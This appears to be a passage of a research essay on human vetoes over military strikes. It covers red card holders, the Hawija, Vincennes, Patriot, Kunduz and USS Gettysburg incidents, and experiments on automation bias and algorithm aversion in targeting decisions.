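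The holder is also better protected, since an American commander cannot court-martial a Danish officer for refusing. But that protection depends on the holder's own government. The Dutch defence minister told the lower house of parliament that the position was not a legal one and was not part of the rules of engagement.

A red card can mean either consent or a veto. The Danish team had to approve each strike. The Dutch defence minister explained in a letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025), that the early Dutch holder could only veto an attack, by showing a red card. During the second Dutch deployment against Islamic State, in 2018, this arrangement was replaced by a National Approval Authority, which had to approve every strike. Its advisers included a pilot, a legal adviser and an intelligence officer.

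### Hawija and the limits of a late check

The Dutch made this change after two of their F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, on the night of 2 June 2015. The bombs set off far more explosives than anyone had expected and destroyed or damaged buildings well beyond the factory. A Dutch commission concluded in January 2025 that the attack had killed at least 70 civilians.

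The targeting process had begun six months earlier, in December 2014, but the Dutch could assess only its final stages and relied entirely on American intelligence. The commission found that the Dutch team in the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar could hardly evaluate this intelligence for itself. According to NL Times, the team lacked intelligence experts and legal advisers. A reviewer who receives a finished nomination from targeting software is in much the same position.

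The holders allowed the strike but asked the Americans to move it from 21:00 to just before midnight, when fewer people were likely to be outside. The commission considered this careful. A refusal power can therefore improve a strike as well as prevent it. Drawing on declassified documents, Treffers (2020) reports in *Airwars learns that another Coalition ally had refused to conduct deadly Hawijah* that the holder knew the damage might exceed the formal estimate. The holder expected it to stay inside the industrial area and not harm people at night, and judged it not excessive. Two days after the attack, the coalition calculated the explosives at more than 18,000 kilograms, and the blast damaged over 400 buildings.

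The red card holder's independence is also disputed. Dutch politicians had presented the holder as a separate authority who reviewed the strike beforehand. NL Times reports that the state's lawyers distanced themselves from this claim in court because case documents contradicted the suggestion that the red card holder was a separate person. A second approval adds much less if the person giving it also helped prepare the attack.

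It is uncertain whether a better team would have refused. The commission thought that proper staffing would have allowed a more careful assessment, but the Dutch government points out that the commission did not conclude the outcome would have been different. The state's lawyers argued that the coalition almost never knew how much explosive such a factory contained, but not knowing could equally have been a reason for caution near a populated area.

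The Netherlands made changes without waiting for the commission. From July 2015 it strengthened the team in Qatar with a legal adviser and, later, intelligence officers. Since July 2020 the ministry has told red card holders more explicitly to ask for information about the risk to civilians. In future missions it wants the approval team to be based, if possible, where the information comes together and the important decisions are made.

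Even a fully staffed team can approve a strike and have doubts afterwards. On 30 August 2015, two Danish F-16s attacked four people and a vehicle in northern Iraq, with approval from Iraqi representatives and the Danish red card team. When the Danes reviewed the cockpit video, they thought some of the people's actions might not have been openly hostile. Airwars recounts that Denmark asked the coalition to investigate and made the matter public within days. The coalition concluded that the people had very probably been planting roadside bombs, and a Danish review agreed. The Danish force still treated raising the doubt as good practice, and its commander said he was pleased that the coalition had taken the suspicion seriously.

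### When a refused target passes to another jet

A red card stops one country's aircraft, but the target stays on the coalition's list and may go to another country's jet. This seems to have happened at Hawija. A senior military official from outside the Netherlands told Treffers that at least one other ally had refused to carry out the strike on the available intelligence before the Dutch did. The claim rests on one unnamed source, and the ally's exact reasons are not public. If the claim is true, another team had enough information to refuse, but its refusal did not protect the people living near the factory.

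Coalitions may also redirect targets before anyone refuses them. Goddard notes that they often compile a matrix of each country's legal positions, so commanders know which forces can do what. This saves time, but a country may then rarely see the targets it would have refused. Robert Hill, Australia's defence minister in 2003, said the Americans "simply don't put us in an awkward position."

The law largely permits this arrangement. In Goddard's analysis, a state is not generally responsible for what its partners do and may fight alongside allies with different standards, but it may share responsibility if it helps with an unlawful attack. A government that refuses to bomb a target but refuels the aircraft that does could therefore still be partly responsible if the attack is unlawful, although lawyers disagree about how much knowledge or intent this requires.

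Whether it is ethically acceptable to hand a refused target to another team depends on why the first team refused. If its jet carried the wrong bomb, or its government did not want to attack economic targets, another country can reasonably decide differently. But if the team doubted that the building was military or expected many civilian deaths, the next team needs to know that. The next team may not be told the reason, and the same can happen when a track that one Patriot crew declined reaches another crew.

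### Australian pilots over Iraq

Australia's experience in 2003 is the best-known example of aircrew refusing to bomb targets assigned by an ally. During the drive towards Baghdad, the Americans diverted an Australian F/A-18 Hornet from escort duty to attack a target. The crew did not drop its bombs. Brigadier Mike Hannan, the defence force spokesman, said this was because they could not positively identify the target. Ansley reported at the time that this was the first conflict between the two countries' rules of engagement. Prime Minister John Howard denied that it showed tension between the two commands.

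A year later Frank Walker reported in the Sydney Morning Herald that Australian pilots had refused to bomb on up to 40 missions. The Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement* includes long extracts from his article. Walker's main source, Squadron Leader Daryl Pudney, said the public had heard about one pilot in one incident, "but it was all of us several times." Pilots broke off their attacks when what they found at the target did not match their briefing.

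The article's numbers are inconsistent. It says that each of 14 pilots aborted three or four runs, or 42 to 56 in total. Pudney gave a range of one to half a dozen per pilot, or 14 to 84 in total. The Australian War Memorial's *Australians in Iraq 2003* records that Australia sent 14 Hornets, so the article may have counted aircraft as pilots. The Memorial gives a total of 350 combat sorties over Iraq but no figure for aborted attacks. If the figure of 40 is right and each abort came on a separate sortie, about 11% of combat sorties included one.

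The defence force publicly confirmed one abort during the war, and the official accounts do not confirm the figure of 40. A pilot's recollection is good evidence that aborts were common, but weaker evidence of the squadron's total. The safest conclusion is that Australian pilots aborted attacks repeatedly and that nobody has published a reliable count.

Walker wrote that the pilots had "defied" American orders. Pudney's account sounds more like ordinary professional judgement. He said the pilots checked that they had reached the right place, compared the target with their national rules of engagement and dropped bombs only if they were completely sure. Pudney added that commanders, not pilots, had made some of the decisions. An article on the World Socialist Web Site took the aborts as a sign of misgivings about the invasion's legality, but nothing in Pudney's remarks supports this.

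The pilots were in an unusually strong position. They answered to an Australian chain of command, their rules required them to be certain of the target, and they could see the target for themselves. Their superiors also defended them in public. Hannan said the crew's choice reflected the force's commitment to the laws of armed conflict, and that such decisions fell to "ordinary young Australians, often in a split second."

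When Australian jets returned to Iraq in 2014 to fight Islamic State, the main check had moved from the cockpit to a headquarters. Air Commodore Philip Gordon, who commanded the air task group in 2016 and 2017, told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that a national targeting cell approved strikes and an Australian target engagement authority had the final decision. Bombs were still released less than ten minutes after a request. Because others had already identified and authorised the targets, pilots thought little about whether they had the right one and worried more about entering the numbers correctly.

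This system gives the person deciding more expertise, including legal and intelligence advice that a pilot cannot get at high speed. It may also make the pilot less likely to question the target. The 2003 aborts happened because aircrew compared the briefing with the ground below them. A headquarters cell that relied on the briefing could miss the same discrepancy.

Gordon described times when the Australians told the Americans that they could not attack a target and explained why. The Americans sometimes agreed and dropped the target altogether. In those cases, the refusal helped the people on the ground as well as the refusing country, because the Australians persuaded their ally. Gordon did not say how often this happened.

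He also said that refusing a lawful and proportionate strike could be "incredibly damaging" to how the Americans and other partners saw Australia, especially if friendly troops were taking losses. A national officer with full authority to refuse still has to consider the alliance and the soldiers who may die without air support.

### What the working practices share

The practices differ most in what happens immediately after someone objects.

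| Practice | Who can object | Words or action | Reason needed first? | Immediate effect | Who can restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check firing | Anyone | "Check firing" | No | All guns stop | Those controlling the guns |
| Air attack abort | Controller or aircrew | "Abort, abort, abort" | No | Aircraft ends its run | Controller, with a new clearance |
| Reaper crew | Any crew member | Plain speech | Usually given | Crew holds fire | Pilot |
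| Two-person rule | Either officer | Not turning the key | No | That crew cannot launch | Other crews can launch |
| Forceful backup | Any watchstander | Plain speech | Yes | Depends on the officer in charge | Officer in charge |
| Red card | National officer | Refusing approval or vetoing | Usually given to the coalition | That nation's jets do not strike | Coalition can use another nation's jets |

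All of these practices except forceful backup stop at least one crew's attack before anyone has settled who is right. The person objecting needs only a doubt, which is checked afterwards. An operator who refuses a direct order is in the opposite position.

The right to object belongs to everyone in a particular job or to everyone present, so using it does not mark anyone as disloyal. Crews know in advance what to say and how to respond. A loader who calls "check firing" is following a drill that the whole battery has practised. Without such a drill, anyone who objected during an attack would have to challenge both the decision and the way the crew normally works.

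People who can stop an attack usually cannot restart it alone. This limits the damage from a mistaken or malicious objection, because someone with wider responsibility can examine the objection and resume the attack. It also creates the main weakness of the two-person rule and the red card, since another crew can carry out the attack without anyone answering the objection.

The more useful practices bring in someone who has different information. A pilot who can see the ground can correct a controller's description, and an observer can correct a gun crew. The Dutch team at Hawija had more formal authority than either, but it relied on the Americans' intelligence.

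## Who was right when crews and machines disagreed?

Letting a loader or a sensor operator stop an attack makes sense if their doubts are right often enough to justify the delay. People who argue about this usually cite a few famous incidents. In the best known, a Soviet officer correctly disbelieved a computer. The others offer weaker support for trusting human judgement.

### The missile warning of 1983

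On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. According to Arab News, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

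In later interviews, Petrov gave other reasons. The staff watching the satellite pictures had seen no missiles, and he did not fully trust a system that had only recently entered service. The protocol required him to go by the computer. It set no deadline, but a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, so every minute he spent thinking left his superiors one minute less to decide. He also said he was never completely sure that the alarm was false.

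Petrov's main argument relied on his knowledge of how a country would start a nuclear war, which the computer did not take into account, and not on a better sensor. But the argument could have failed, because a small opening strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership would have looked much like what he saw on his screen.

Arab News, like most retellings, probably gives Petrov too much credit when it says he prevented a mistaken nuclear retaliation. He had no missiles to launch, and ground radars might have contradicted the satellites before anyone with missiles decided to use them. Petrov thought that if he had passed on the warning, "nobody would have said a word against it." He may have been right, but the Soviet Union never published an investigation, and the story comes largely from what he said years later.

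### The airliner that the crew thought was diving

The cruiser USS Vincennes had one of the first Aegis combat systems. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

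Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation. His team could compare the crew's memories with data that Aegis had recorded, and the two differed on nearly everything that mattered:

- Several sailors remembered the aircraft descending towards the ship and speeding up. The recordings showed it climbing steadily.
- Shortly before the launch, the crew had its height as about 7,800 feet and its speed as about 450 knots. The recordings gave about 12,000 feet and 380 knots.
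- An operator reported a military identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The recordings contained only a civilian one.

Investigators thought the operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. From then on, the crew treated the contact as an F-14. Investigators concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had probably led sailors to fit later readings to what they already expected. The sailors had some reason for that expectation, because a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had tracked the jet without firing at it.

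Aegis was right about the aircraft's height and direction, but its display did not make them easy to see. It gave the height as a number without showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. The crew may also have confused two track numbers. When the ships combined their radar data, the airliner received a new number, and the system reused its old one for another aircraft, which was descending. A sailor who looked up the old number would have read out the wrong aircraft's height.

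At least one officer in the Vincennes's control room warned that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged the warning. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw that the aircraft was climbing, as the Vincennes's own system also showed, and did not think it was a threat. But he deferred to the Vincennes. He later said he had assumed that its crew, with their better equipment, knew something he didn't.

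Crew members identified the aircraft as an F-14, but measurements from the ship's Aegis system contradicted them. Anyone who refused to fire would have been trusting Aegis's data over their shipmates' judgment.

### One minute to decide in Kuwait

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's computer had labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, so the Patriot crew believed it was flying straight at them.

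The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the computer had applied this label because the Tornado's speed and angle of descent happened to meet the criteria the Army had programmed into it, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

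The Patriot also queried the jet electronically and received no reply. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for another mode that might have identified the jet. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture.

The crew had about a minute, and there is no record of anyone doubting the label. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. The crew and the machine therefore did not disagree. The crew's consent was required and they gave it, but it added no information because everything they knew about the target came from the computer.

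The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A brief delay might have saved the two men even if nobody in the battery had suspected a mistake. But if the computer's original classification had been correct, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew.

### The coordinates at Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The organisation counted 42 dead. The plane's intended target was an Afghan intelligence headquarters about 400 metres away, which the Taliban had seized.

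US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. The gunship had taken off early, without a full briefing and without the list of protected sites, which included the hospital. On the way to the target, the crew believed somebody had fired a missile at them and moved to a wider orbit. They entered the correct coordinates for the headquarters, but the targeting system was less accurate from that distance, and the sensors pointed at an empty field.

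The crew were right to distrust the system, because it showed them a field when their target was a headquarters. They looked nearby for a large building that fitted the description they had been given, and found the hospital.

The gunship then returned to its original, closer orbit. The coordinates had not changed, but the sensors now pointed to the correct building. A sensor operator noticed this and told the rest of the crew that the coordinates matched a different compound. The crew asked the controller on the ground to describe the target again. The controller could not see either building, and his description also fitted the hospital. The crew relied on the visual match and opened fire.

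The crew did not have to decide within seconds. They had seen no hostile activity at the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the list of protected sites but did not realize that the coordinates matched a site on it. Hospital staff reached American officers by telephone during the attack, which lasted about half an hour, but commanders understood the mistake only after the gunship had stopped firing.

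Kunduz is hard to fit to a simple rule about whether to trust the crew or the system. The system was wrong when the crew first overruled it, but right by the time they fired. The crew had good reason to reject its first reading, but they kept distrusting it after that reason no longer applied. The sensor operator rightly raised a doubt, and the crew checked it, but with someone who had no better view than they did.

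### USS Gettysburg

People had the most chances to speak up in the most recent of these incidents. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for defending the ships sailing with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against air attack. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier.

The pilot of the first jet thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards him. He and his weapon systems officer ejected, and both survived. According to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025), the cruiser fired at a second jet 92 seconds later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the second crew had a hand on the ejection handle when they saw the missile's motor burn out, and that the missile passed one or two plane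 lengths behind them. The cruiser nearly fired at a third jet, but WHRO reports that somebody on board yelled "abort" and the attack stopped.

The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions.

#### What the screens showed

Hours before the shooting, the Truman had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern, according to Air Force Times.

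The jets that the Gettysburg later targeted appeared on its screens as "unknown." Aegis had therefore failed to recognise them as friendly, but the crew, not Aegis, identified them as missiles.

The cruiser's Identification Friend or Foe system (IFF), which sends a coded query to an aircraft and checks for a reply, was malfunctioning. Link 16, the data link through which friendly ships and aircraft share their positions, had also malfunctioned in the preceding hours and weeks, including an outage from about six until nine that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty.

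The identification fault affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told The War Zone that it existed "across the board," and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, but this is hard to reconcile with its own account of the faults or the investigators' findings.

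The crew in the ship's combat information center, where sailors watch the screens and control the weapons, had changed shifts as the jets were returning. The new watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). This mattered a great deal, because a missing reply means much less when the equipment is faulty. A missile never replies. Suppose that friendly jets fail to reply 2% of the time when IFF is working, and 50% of the time when it is not. These figures are invented, but they show the difference:

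*strength of a missing reply = chance that a missile stays silent ÷ chance that a friendly jet appears silent*

With working equipment, a missing reply is 50 times more likely from a missile than from a friendly jet, but with the faulty equipment it is only twice as likely. A sailor who did not know about the fault would have mistaken weak evidence of a missile for strong evidence.

The Navy's identification practice made this worse. A year after the Vincennes incident, U.S. Naval Institute (1989) reported that an aircraft that failed to prove itself friendly would almost certainly be judged hostile. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes much the same rule for the night of the shooting. He writes that the ships were under attack and were to destroy anything they had not positively identified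 as friendly. Under such a rule, a fault in the ship's own equipment counts against the aircraft.

#### What people knew

The crew had other ways to identify the jets. The Washington Times quotes the investigators as finding "multiple data points" that should have indicated friendly aircraft. Both jets were flying towards their own carrier while jets were landing on it. But people on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

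The cruiser Gettysburg took no part in preparing the strikes, and members of its watch did not understand when the jets would leave or come back, according to The Aviationist. In the 45 days before the incident, the ship had spent only seven days with the carrier's group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a training exercise for the whole group from ten days to two. Some sailors on the cruiser had been on watch for more than nine hours, according to WHRO.

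Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The crew trusted the system to recognise friendly aircraft, so when it labelled the jets "unknown", they went further and concluded that the jets were not friendly.

#### Who objected, and who heard

According to Air Force Times, the strike group's military lawyer was the first on its staff to notice a problem. At about the time of the first shot, the lawyer saw that something others had identified as an anti-ship missile was marked with the blue symbols of friendly aircraft. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

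News of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who ran the strike group's watch on the admiral's behalf, did not order anyone to hold or cease fire. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire did go out, but that people ignored or did not hear them. The carrier and the cruiser also gave the aircrews conflicting information.

Eyer describes two earlier warnings. In one, an operator on the Gettysburg identified a jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer system and the operator did not follow up by voice. In the other, someone on the carrier said on the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for people to take notice. Eyer wrote this from unnamed sources while the investigation was still open, and the public accounts of the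 report do not confirm either warning. If he is right, at least two people had correctly identified the jet before the first missile was launched.

By pressing the button, the operator entered correct information into a system that was already losing messages. The shout of "abort" carried less information because it did not identify the aircraft, but everyone within earshot knew what to do.

#### Did they have time?

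The investigators rejected a lack of time as the explanation. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident." A lack of time had been a natural explanation soon after the incident, when Fortune (2024) pointed out that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide. According to the report, the watchstanders had failed to apply forceful backup, the Navy's norm for speaking up. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists the lack of forceful backup on the cruiser among the causes.

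The finding is most convincing for the second jet. People had 92 seconds after the first launch to stop a second, and by then they had the lawyer's observation and probably the radio call. The investigators said the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stepped in before the second shot. For the first jet, the finding depends more on what watchstanders could have put together from scattered information, and the redactions make that hard for outsiders to judge.

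The admiral had what Eyer calls "command by negation." Hodges, the captain of the Gettysburg, could decide to fire without asking, and the admiral or the battle watch captain could veto his decision at any moment. The investigators found that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team was unable to help him regain it. They called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it.

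Hodges left his post in January 2025, at the end of what The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour. Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that a senior Navy official said the service had taken action against all the operators involved, which could range from removing a sailor's watch qualification to procedures under military law. The Navy has not published the details, so sailors cannot learn from the public report whether the Navy punished anyone for staying silent or only those who took part in the decision to fire.

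Better machines had not solved the problem. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* noted that the Gettysburg had a far more advanced version of Aegis than the Vincennes, and much better networked sensors. But its crew got more of their information through those networks, and when the networks failed, the crew did not know what was missing.

### Why famous cases give no error rate

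| Incident and result | What the machine indicated | What the people deciding believed | Time available | Who voiced doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983: no launch | Five American missiles | A false alarm | Minutes, with missiles due in about half an hour | Petrov |
| Vincennes, 1988: 290 dead | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A descending F-14 | About seven minutes | An officer on board |
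| Patriot, 2003: two dead | An anti-radiation missile | The same | About one minute | Nobody on record |
| Kunduz, 2015: 42 dead | An empty field, then the correct building | That the hospital was the target | No fixed limit | A sensor operator |
| Gettysburg, 2024: one jet lost, no deaths | Unknown aircraft | Cruise missiles | 92 seconds between the two shots | Aircrew by radio, and someone who yelled "abort" |

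Petrov correctly judged that his machine was wrong. In Kuwait, the crew and the machine were both wrong. On the Vincennes and over Kunduz, the equipment had the correct information when the crews fired. The Gettysburg's equipment was inconclusive rather than wrong, but the crew reached the wrong conclusion.

A right to refuse therefore cannot rest on the idea that people see targets better than machines do. These cases suggest that it could rest instead on the need to stop and check when two sources of information about a target conflict, as they did in both cases, whichever source is right. Refusing to fire does not necessarily mean overruling the machine. A refusal on the Vincennes would have been consistent with the computer's data, and one over Kunduz would have been consistent with the coordinates.

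But the five cases make stopping look better than it is, because nothing the crews fired at or Petrov's computer reported was a real threat. A rule of never firing would have got all five right, though it would have failed on the Stark, where the crew held fire and 37 sailors died. Few people remember that Patriot crews shot down Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 2003 war by trusting the same kind of machine that mislabelled the Tornado.

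Counting known incidents also can't show how often crews are right. Calculating an error rate requires the number of mistakes and the number of decisions, and famous incidents supply only some of the mistakes. Suppose that crews overrule a machine 100 times during a war and are right 90 times. Most of the 90 go unrecorded because the aircraft lands safely. If investigators look into five of the ten mistakes and one of the 90 successes, the public record will contain six cases. Crews will have been wrong in five of them, or 83%, when their real error rate was 10%. If journalists preferred stories about heroic officers, the record would understate the error rate instead.

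Whether a mistake becomes known also depends on luck. If the Gettysburg had fired only the second missile, the Navy might have recorded a near miss that the public never heard about. Business Insider reports that in February 2024, the crew of a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an American Reaper drone, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar had malfunctioned.

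Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. In each attempt, crews identified tracks, mostly correctly as far as anyone knows, and someone may have persuaded a captain not to fire. An error rate for the Red Sea would have to include all of those decisions, but the investigation into the Gettysburg covers only one night.

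## Do human vetoes make targeting more accurate?

A veto makes targeting more accurate only if the person holding it is more likely to refuse a wrong nomination than a right one. War records can't show how often crews are right to overrule a machine. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every trial, so they can count how often people accept the machine's wrong answers (automation bias) and reject its right ones (algorithm aversion).

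### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct experimental test of automation bias in a military population. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken part in the same experiment in a nine-country survey in 2022.

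Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice attempts with feedback, participants completed ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds an AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered an identification, after which they could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing tests.

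The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The researchers also built a statistical model using only the trials with wrong advice, which better measures how often bad advice succeeds. The estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

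Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when their adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still under test. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. Civilians responded about equally to well-tested advisers and those still under test. If serving officers behave like the cadets, telling reviewers how thoroughly a system has been tested could change how readily they challenge it.

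Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. Skill is another possible explanation. Cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap between the groups remained when the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. The two groups also differed in nationality, and the civilians took part before AI chatbots became widespread.

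### What the experiment counted as aversion

Kahn and colleagues also recorded algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. On its face, this means that people rejected correct advice nearly half the time and that West Point's training did not help.

The published totals cast doubt on that reading. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals seem to include all the easier trials with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice. That gives about 519 trials, and the published total is 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580, and the published total is 1,592.

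If keeping a first answer counted as rejecting the AI's advice, a cadet who correctly said "enemy", heard the AI say "enemy" and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases from its measures of reliance, because when the first answer and the advice match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

A rough correction is possible. The AI was right in about half the trials. If participants' first answers in the easier rounds were right as often as in practice, the figures come out like this:

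| Rough estimate | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with correct AI advice | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already right | 199 | 414 |
| Correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer | 59 | 382 |
| Participant kept the wrong answer anyway | 30 (51%) | 304 (80%) |

On these assumptions, cadets were much better than civilians at accepting correct advice, although the published rates are almost identical. But the estimate depends heavily on how accurate the cadets' first answers were. If 85% of those answers were right instead of 77%, cadets would have kept a wrong answer in only about a quarter of the disagreements. It is safest to conclude that the 44–45% figures do not measure how often people reject good advice, and that the cadets' real rate is unknown.

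Kahn and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They also tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether people miss a threat because the AI raised no alarm.

### When people cannot check the advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance on AI in an earlier pair of experiments. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemy fighters and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then gave a final identification and chose whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

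In the first experiment, 135 people's initial identifications were right 72.1% of the time. The robot told participants it could be wrong, but when it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. In the second experiment, which varied how human the robot looked, participants again deferred to the robot in most disagreements.

Participants retained some judgement, since they were more likely to change a wrong first answer than a right one. If they had reversed their answers regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. Those who kept their answers had also been more confident beforehand, at 66 out of 100 compared with 49 for those who changed them. Confidence gave some indication of who was right, but participants still gave up too many correct answers.

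Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not design the task to reproduce military targeting. The main difference between their experiment and the West Point one is probably that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their fading memory of the symbol.

Australian research supports this explanation. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2024), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed people simulated battlefield scenes and asked whether they would shoot. For some participants, software labelled objects on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels did not significantly improve or worsen their decisions.

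However, people can still be misled by a wrong AI suggestion when they can see the image themselves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was normally about 80% but fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell. Judging a grainy drone video of a man on a road may be more like reading a mammogram than recognizing a clear outline of an aircraft.

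### What serving personnel did

Cadets are not yet officers, so the Israeli military personnel in a newer study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), are closer to the operators in question. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

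*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

The result challenges the common assumption that soldiers defer to computers, but it concerns their willingness to approve strikes, not their accuracy. Suppose an officer approves 80% of the strikes that analysts propose and 70% of those that software proposes. Whether this lower trust in the software is good judgement or harmful prejudice depends on whether the software is wrong more often than the analysts. Either way, the officer may be missing most of the mistakes from both sources.

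The finding also appears to conflict with the Israeli officers' disputed account of approving Lavender's targets in 20 seconds each, but both could be true. An experiment can reproduce the screen, but its participants don't have dozens more targets to review that day.

When Shereshevsky and his colleagues gave participants more detailed information, the gap between the human and machine sources disappeared. They interpret this as a sign that participants evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. This would be an improvement if the information helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, but a persuasive explanation can also lead people to approve a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely.

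In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study that compared robot and human advisers, several military participants wrote that a computer could not understand right and wrong. Nobody mentioned following the robot blindly, but this is weak evidence about automation bias because people who defer to a machine may not notice it, and few would admit it if they did.

### Are people and software better together?

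Work outside the military gives a broader picture. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, using a measure called Hedges' *g*:

*g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation*

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. A positive *g* here means that people working with AI did better than whatever the researchers compared them with.

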